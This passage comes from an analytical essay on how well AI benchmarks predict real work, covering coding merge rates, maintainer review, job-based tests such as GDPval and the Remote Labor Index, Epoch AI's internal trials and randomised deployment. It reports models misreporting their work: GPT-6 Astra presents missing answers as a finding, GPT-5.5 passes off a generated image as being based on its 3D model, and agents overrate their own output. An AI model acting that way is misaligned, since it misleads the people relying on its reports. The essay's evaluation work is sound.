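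The upgrades are stronger evidence against a full carry-over. The same proportional assumption predicts an average rise of about 1.4 points, but the upper end of the interval is +0.2. However, developers chose whether to switch, and a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed that week. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who did not switch, the interval widened to −3.1 to +0.9. With each developer weighted equally, it ran from −2.5 to +2.5, which does include the predicted rise.

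A more serious problem is that a merge mostly records the author's own view that the work is done. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical wait was less than half an hour.

Counting merged changes also leaves out the effort involved. A developer with a weaker model can spend all afternoon asking for corrections before submitting code that works. With a better model, the same code might be ready in an hour, but it would still count as one merged change.

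The weekly count partly avoids this, because developers who save time could finish more and the count has no upper limit. But the interval is still consistent with a gain of 10%, or half a day in a five-day week, which an employer would pay for. Hua also counted only one week before and one week after each release, and developers may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

Failed automated checks give the clearest evidence. Many projects run tests on each proposed change, and 19% of the changes tested this way failed at least one, which left plenty of room for improvement. If failures had fallen by the same proportion as on the benchmark, the rate would have dropped by about five percentage points after an upgrade. Instead it rose by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.0. A five-point fall therefore seems very unlikely, although developers may have run the same tests privately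 and fixed problems before submitting.

Hua suggests that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already handle. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work. If Hua is right, SWE-Bench Pro may rank the models correctly on hard tasks even though developers get little more done with the higher-scoring model. Hua found no sign that developers gave newer models harder tasks, but the measures of difficulty were rough, such as the length of a change's description.

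The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code changes name the model in the description, where Hua could find it. Those changes had a similar merge rate to other Claude Code changes, but the developers behind them may still work differently.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Another person's review is a stricter test of a code change than its author's own approval. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using about two weeks before METR published the review. The tasks came from three projects that the maintainers worked on, and nobody told them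 which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own earlier judgments, much as supervisors do when they rate employees. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

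After this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were still 24 points higher, on average, than the maintainers' scores. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would have failed review. Some of it didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was needlessly long or didn't follow the project's conventions. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 to 43 points.

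This is good evidence against reading a benchmark score as the share of real tasks a model can complete. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. That difference, and the fact that Hua's developers approved their own code, probably explain why they merged over 90% of their changes while METR's maintainers rejected so many.

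METR's estimates of each model's time horizon are also relevant to the ranking claim. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
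| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models that rank best and worst on the tests keep their places in the maintainers' ranking, but GPT-5 drops from second to a tie for last because the maintainers thought its code was much lower in quality. The two rankings correlate at about 0.46, but with only five models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to nearly perfect. The time horizons are also uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths.

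It is less clear whether acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, and METR calls its evidence for this weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

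Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, concluding that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The blog post fits several lines to the five acceptance rates and finds that a flat one predicts each omitted point best. Five noisy points can't support that conclusion. With 95 tasks, an acceptance rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so steady progress could easily look flat. Acceptance rates also miss some progress. METR found that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures moved from not passing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code. The newest model in the data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by the end of 2026.

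Some newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgment in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what code they would accept. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, had the highest FrontierCode scores at launch, with 34.3% on the main set and 13.4% on the hardest, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). The two benchmarks' tasks also differ in difficulty, so the stricter standard explains only part of the drop. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

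### From lines of code to released software

Even code that a maintainer accepts is only a step towards software people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately.

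The tools came in three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second consists of agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and the third consists of agents that can work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

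| Outcome | Autocomplete only | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | about 30% |

For the same tools, a study that counted commits would therefore report an effect six times as large as one that counted releases. Lines of code are the least reliable measure, because agents tend to write longer code than people do.

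Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the steps people still do, such as review and testing. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77 of what it was, so a developer can produce about 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. Their model is more elaborate but uses the same idea.

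The size of these effects is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise. Timing could therefore explain some of the measured gain, though probably not most of it. The percentages also give occasional programmers as much weight as full-time ones. Among the most active quarter of developers, agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 62%, compared with 217% among the least active.

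Use of the finished software may rise even less. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have the time or the means to find them.

These results compare using AI with not using it, so they don't directly test whether a higher benchmark score helps. The result that comes closest is from developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. Their gain in commits was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that better models caused the increase. The rise is hard to reconcile with Hua's result.

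Several things could explain this. The software around the model may have improved at the same time, and Hua didn't study the change to Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for months rather than a week, and they counted commits, an early step in the work where AI has larger effects. A better model could raise commits a lot while barely changing how many finished changes developers merge.

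### The difficulty of measuring useful work

Employers can usually evaluate a hiring test against supervisors' ratings, though these are noisy. AI has no standard equivalent. *Understanding AI* points out that open-ended work by models is hard to judge partly because people struggle to judge the same work by other people.

Measuring how long tasks take would capture time savings that merges leave out. METR did this in a randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR then began a second trial with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

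But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, so the true saving was probably larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

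Ordinary usage records avoid these problems but introduce others. Hua compared all the changes from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026 that named Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Developers merged 91.7% of the Opus 4.8 changes and 89.2% of the Fable 5 changes, so a leaderboard based on merge rates would have ranked Opus 4.8, the lower-scoring model, first. When Hua compared changes by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points and was no longer significant. As with Google's contest winners, much of the apparent difference came from who was in each group.

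A company choosing a coding model has an easier job than a researcher because it only needs to measure outcomes for its own work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compared five collections of Python tasks and found that every pair differed in what the tasks demanded. It suggests that teams compare a benchmark's tasks with the changes they have completed before relying on its scores. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends using benchmarks only to rule out clearly weak models, then trying the rest on five to ten common tasks from the team's own work.

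Ten tasks are enough to show that a model ignores the company's coding rules, but too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If one model can do 80% of a team's tasks and another 70%, and the results are independent, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one on ten tasks about 40% of the time. A team with hundreds of completed changes on record could build a much larger test, although someone would still have to judge whether the code was good enough to keep.

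## Tests built from real jobs

A programming team that turns its own finished changes into a test has built a work sample. Several organisations have built similar tests for other jobs. A model might prepare a price quote, redesign a ring or value a company, and graders compare the result with what a professional would have delivered. If puzzles predict poorly because they don't resemble real work, these tests should predict competence better.

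Hiring research only mildly supports tests built from real jobs, since the revised estimates put work samples barely ahead of cognitive ability tests as predictors of job performance. But people choosing an AI model often want to know whether it can do a task at all, and watching it try is a more direct way to find out than relying on any correlation.

### Three imitations of paid work

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests built from real jobs for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* OpenAI built GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI), and Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks for AI developers, built APEX-Agents.

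| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Type of work | 44 mostly digital occupations | Freelance projects such as design, video and audio | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Clients had paid for them | Experts wrote them |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
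| Grading | Experts compare the work with a professional's | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks a list of facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to send a client a quote. It receives the client's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Graders compare the model's spreadsheet with an expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

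The RLI uses old commissions from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Clients had paid an average of about $600 for each project, and the researchers paid the freelancers an average of $41 for a copy of the work. The AI model gets the client's brief and files, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its version at least as good as the freelancer's. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. The freelancer reportedly spent 60 hours on it. The researchers chose projects that judges could assess by looking or listening, so the test contains a lot of design work and very little writing.

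APEX-Agents gives the model a simulated office computer with many files unrelated to the task. A model that has to decide whether a company's data breach exposed personal data under EU law, for example, will also find papers about another client and privacy laws from outside the EU. Most tasks end in a short written answer, which a second AI model checks against a list of facts. Mercor's experts revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the mix of tasks may not match what bankers and lawyers do in an ordinary week.

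### What the percentages mean

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval because graders preferred its work to the expert's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% ties. They preferred the expert's work in the other 26%. With the same share of ties, a model whose work was preferred exactly as often as the expert's would score 57%. The 74% doesn't mean that the model can do 74% of an occupation. Newer models have probably scored higher since February.

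The same reasoning applies to the RLI. A second freelancer as good as the first would match or beat the original work perhaps 50% to 60% of the time, so a model's score should not be judged against 100%.

Models still fall well short by that measure, but they have improved quickly. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the RLI came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 20%, so Fable 5's lead is fairly secure, but chance could easily explain the gap between the other two.

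Part of the rise came from a better setup. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. The setup can't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 already had more time and software and scored only about 4%.

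Scale AI found that 45.6% of failed submissions at launch were below professional quality, and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including videos that stopped early and empty folders. Employers seldom have to test whether a job candidate will hand in complete work.

Even an acceptable result may not be cheaper than hiring a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost 150/0.158, or about $950, compared with the $600 a client paid a freelancer. Most projects finished below the limit, so the real figure is lower, but it excludes the time a client would need to find the 16 good results in every 100. The projects that models complete may also be the cheaper ones. At launch, the best agent's six acceptable projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each.

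The best score on APEX-Agents rose from 30% in February to 75.5% by late September, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. Mercor revised the tasks between those dates, so the February and September scores may not be comparable. It has also published every task, so developers can practise on them.

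Practice on public tasks can distort a ranking as well as a score. Mercor wrote new questions in the style of BrowseComp, a public test of searching the web. GPT-6 Sol beat Sonnet 5.5 on the original by 89.4% to 86.6%, but lost on Mercor's extended version by 63.2% to 73.0%. Harder questions would explain why both scores fell, but not why the order changed. But Mercor's version has little more than a hundred questions, so chance could have reversed the order.

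### Who checks the work

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so test designers would like to replace them with AI. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the RLI with an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of older models' projects, about the same share as human judges had, and then used it to grade newer models.

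| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.90, but the judge overstated the two new models' success rates by a factor of two to three. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. A company that used the judge to filter a model's work before sending it to clients would send out mostly bad work.

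One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, but today's agents are weak at operating that kind of software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same things as the AI that did the work.

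Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models' answers with one another. Brand and Burnham point out that this version leaves out the experts' work, so it can rank models but can't show whether any of them matches a professional.

Automatic checks can also cover too little of the job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a programming test from Mercor. One task asks the model to write a script that copies a list of users into online storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place. None compares the file with the original list, so a script that made up the users would pass. In 13 of the 25 tasks, work containing wrong data could pass every test.

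Hua and colleagues distinguish this kind of flaw from a limit on what a test is meant to cover. The task says to upload the list, so the test should check the list, and one extra line of test code fixes the flaw. A GDPval task about managing a grant doesn't ask for the sign-off and filing that would follow in a real office. Its score can therefore be sound for the report itself, but it isn't proof that the model can manage grants.

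### What the tasks leave out

In all three tests, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. Brand and Burnham concluded in February 2026 that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole jobs. An employee has to find out what the client wants, show a draft, respond to criticism and keep the company's policies in mind. GDPval and the RLI also supply all the files a model needs and few others, which is more realistic for a freelancer than for someone in an office.

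They still expected scores to rise along with usefulness. If models mastered these tests, people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Their objection is about what the tasks contain, so the large gains since February don't weaken it.

Fixed tasks also go out of date. About 5% of the GDPval tasks Brand and Burnham examined are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

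The tests also leave out most of the labour market, which is a larger omission. According to *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), Wang and colleagues (2026) matched benchmarks for AI agents to occupations and found that the benchmarks strongly favour computing and mathematics and barely represent large parts of the job market. GDPval's 44 occupations are an improvement, but OpenAI chose them partly because people do them on a computer. Someone forecasting AI's effect on all employment would have to guess about the other occupations.

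Narrow coverage can be an advantage for a buyer whose field is included. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government and real estate out of their GDPx benchmark and concentrated on fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most.

The time a job takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, so forecasters can't rely on it to fill the gaps. Assuming that quick tasks are easy for AI and long ones are hard has worked fairly well for programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer. The models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

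### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own tasks and grading the results as it would an employee's. Epoch AI began doing this in February 2026, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents tasks from his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that regular trials like this would reveal things that benchmarks miss. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

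The October 2026 version tested six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and study design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no help. Graders scored the work against a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

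Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but a model with that average may complete few tasks acceptably. Some requirements are much easier than others, as Hong and colleagues note, and one serious failure can spoil a piece of work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it will do so 14% of the time, and at 95% it will do so 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an average can rise a long way before many tasks become acceptable.

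GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, including its reasoning. Astra set the budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, when it could have raised the limit and repeated those runs. The finished report would have misled readers about the models, and they might not have noticed unless they checked the individual runs.

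Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when it made a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style to copy, but it put so much information in the chart that the message was hard to see. Epoch's own designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgment.

Epoch had removed one task before the final results because the models had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. That result led directly to real use, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because the task was removed, the remaining tasks are partly selected for what models can't yet do, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's routine work AI can handle.

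In November, Hong reported results for six models, including two new releases. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, but in analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which fits the overconfidence the Center for AI Safety saw in agents on the RLI.

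OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". At Epoch, the same model's work would have needed revision every time, though some of its outputs may well match the standards of some industries.

### Do job-based tests rank models better?

Epoch's results did show a difference that its general index did not. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index but 17 points apart on the job-based tasks. In October, Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart, but the two tied on the job-based tasks.

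The reliability of the 17-point gap depends on the number of tasks and how much the gap varies between them. If there were again 11 tasks, and the standard error was about 6 points, as estimated for the October pair, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. If the gap varied more from task to task, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points and the result would be borderline.

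A reliable difference at Epoch might still not hold elsewhere, because one employer chose the tasks and graded the work, partly against a house style. Even supervisors in the same organisation often disagree about the same employee.

Other job-based tests rank the models differently. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on GDPx and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. With 206 tasks, the standard error of that 2.9-point difference is nearly 4 points, so the two may be equally good at this mix of work. Safety filters also lower some scores by stopping models from attempting certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Kan and colleagues consider it reasonable either to count these refusals as failures or to leave them out. A biologist choosing a model should count them, because the model won't do the tasks it refuses.

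Mercor's own tests also rank different models first. Sonnet 5.5 led on APEX-Agents and Opus 5.5 on programming and accounting, mostly by less than the margin of error. On a fourth test, which requires only written answers to single questions, three of the top four were versions of Muse Spark. No version of Muse Spark appears in the top five on the other tests. Mercor may not have run every model on every test, but a buyer who needed an agent would have been unwise to choose one from the written-answer rankings.

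A rough ranking of models may not require work samples. Krishnan and colleagues wrote 480 quiz questions for 116 occupations, drawing on sources such as regulators and licensing bodies, and gave them to 15 models without web access. One question was what concentration of anaesthetic gas is safe for a vet to work in. The quiz is very different from GDPval's spreadsheets and reports, but the two ranked the models they had in common very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. If eight models had scores on both, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.53 to 0.98.

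We would expect this from the leaderboard studies, and Wan and colleagues' cheap occupational tests also predicted GDPval rankings fairly well. If a quiz can reproduce GDPval's ranking, then hiring so many experts mainly gave OpenAI evidence about how the models compare with a professional.

The quiz can't provide that evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 62% of the questions correctly, but that score doesn't show what share of anyone's work it could do. Results for single occupations are even weaker evidence, because the quiz has an average of only about four questions per occupation. GPT-5.4, for example, scored zero for actuaries.

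None of this establishes which type of test better predicts results at work, because almost nobody has compared test scores with what happened when companies used the models. No such comparison seems to have been published for GDPval, the RLI or APEX-Agents. These tests resemble work, and the results of some agree, but by the standard psychologists apply to hiring tests, their predictive validity is unknown.

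### What a work sample can show without a correlation

A defender of work samples can answer that some conclusions don't need a correlation. If an applicant transcribes a memo without errors, the employer knows she can do it without following a hundred typists for a year. Similarly, Epoch learned that Fable 5.1 could make basic charts by having it make some and looking at them.

I think this reply is right, and it gives job-based tests an advantage over puzzles. A perfect score on coloured grids supports a conclusion about charts only if further evidence links the two. With a work sample, most of that link is already there because the tasks come from the job.

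However, a test result is evidence of how a model would do a job only to the extent that the test resembles the job. If the test checks that a file exists but not what is in it, a pass shows only that the model can create a file. If the model is given the right documents, a pass doesn't show that it could have found them. An employer can address both problems by keeping the test conditions close to those of the job and grading everything that the next person to use the work will rely on.

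The number of tasks matters too, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. If it passes n tasks in a row and they are a random sample of the work, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeded at all 11 tasks, the number in Epoch's October test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. For GDPval's 30 tasks per occupation, the limit is about 10%. An employer who wanted to be confident of a failure rate below 1% would need to see about 300 successes and no failures. Epoch didn't need that many for its chart task, because somebody there can see at a glance whether a chart is wrong. A law firm would need a longer record, since an unnoticed error in a legal filing does far more harm.

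When a model fails a work sample, the result shows only that it can't do the task in that setup, which an employer might be able to improve. For example, the test might have lacked the right software or allowed no second attempt, and both would be easy to change in practice. Brand and Burnham suspected that APEX-Agents understated what models could do, because it made them use 79 unfamiliar tools instead of ordinary programming tools they already knew.

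Doing a job takes more than doing every task in its description. It also requires noticing which tasks need doing, putting them in order, and handling whatever the description left out. Employers face the same difficulty with people, and many deal with it by hiring on probation.

### Probation for a model

Trial deployment is the nearest equivalent of probation. A company gives a model real tasks for a limited period, has people check everything, and records what they accept, how long corrections take and which errors people find later. The trial includes much that a work sample omits, such as vague requests, interruptions and colleagues who misread the result. It tests the model on the company's own work, so the only gap between the test and what it should predict is the difference between the trial period and what follows.

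Published accounts of such trials are mostly informal. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens trying it on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer, but they had no comparison group or fixed standard. Epoch's graders found plenty to reject in the same model's work. Both accounts can be true if the tasks and expectations differed.

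A trial of one model also can't show whether another would have done better. To find out, a company can assign each incoming task to one of two models at random and compare the results. Randomisation stops people from saving their hardest tasks for the model they think is best. It works most reliably if the software picks the model after someone has submitted the task and doesn't reveal which one it picked.

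METR's second trial with programmers had problems because some of them withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This should matter less when comparing two good models, since everyone gets AI help either way.

The main cost is the number of tasks. Suppose that people accept a share p of one model's work and q of the other's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about this many tasks:

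n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

If the rates are 80% and 75%, each model needs about 1,090 tasks. At 15 minutes per task, checking both models' work would take about 545 hours. If the rates are 82% and 65%, about 100 tasks per model are enough. A company that would check the work anyway pays only for the record-keeping and the worse model's mistakes. Small firms will often have too few similar tasks to detect anything but a large difference.

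Very little research of this type is public, and no company seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned competing models to its employees' real tasks and measured the finished work. LMArena chooses models at random but records only visitors' votes. Breda and colleagues' medical study randomised styles of conversation rather than models, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 wasn't randomised. Developers with millions of users could run such a trial cheaply, and may already do so privately.

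Trials can also take too long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a company that put the first model on a three-month probation would have finished after its replacement was on sale. The company could still reuse some of the work by saving each task with its original files and the version that people finally accepted. The next model could then attempt the same tasks within a day, and the company would need a live trial only if that model did well enough to justify one.
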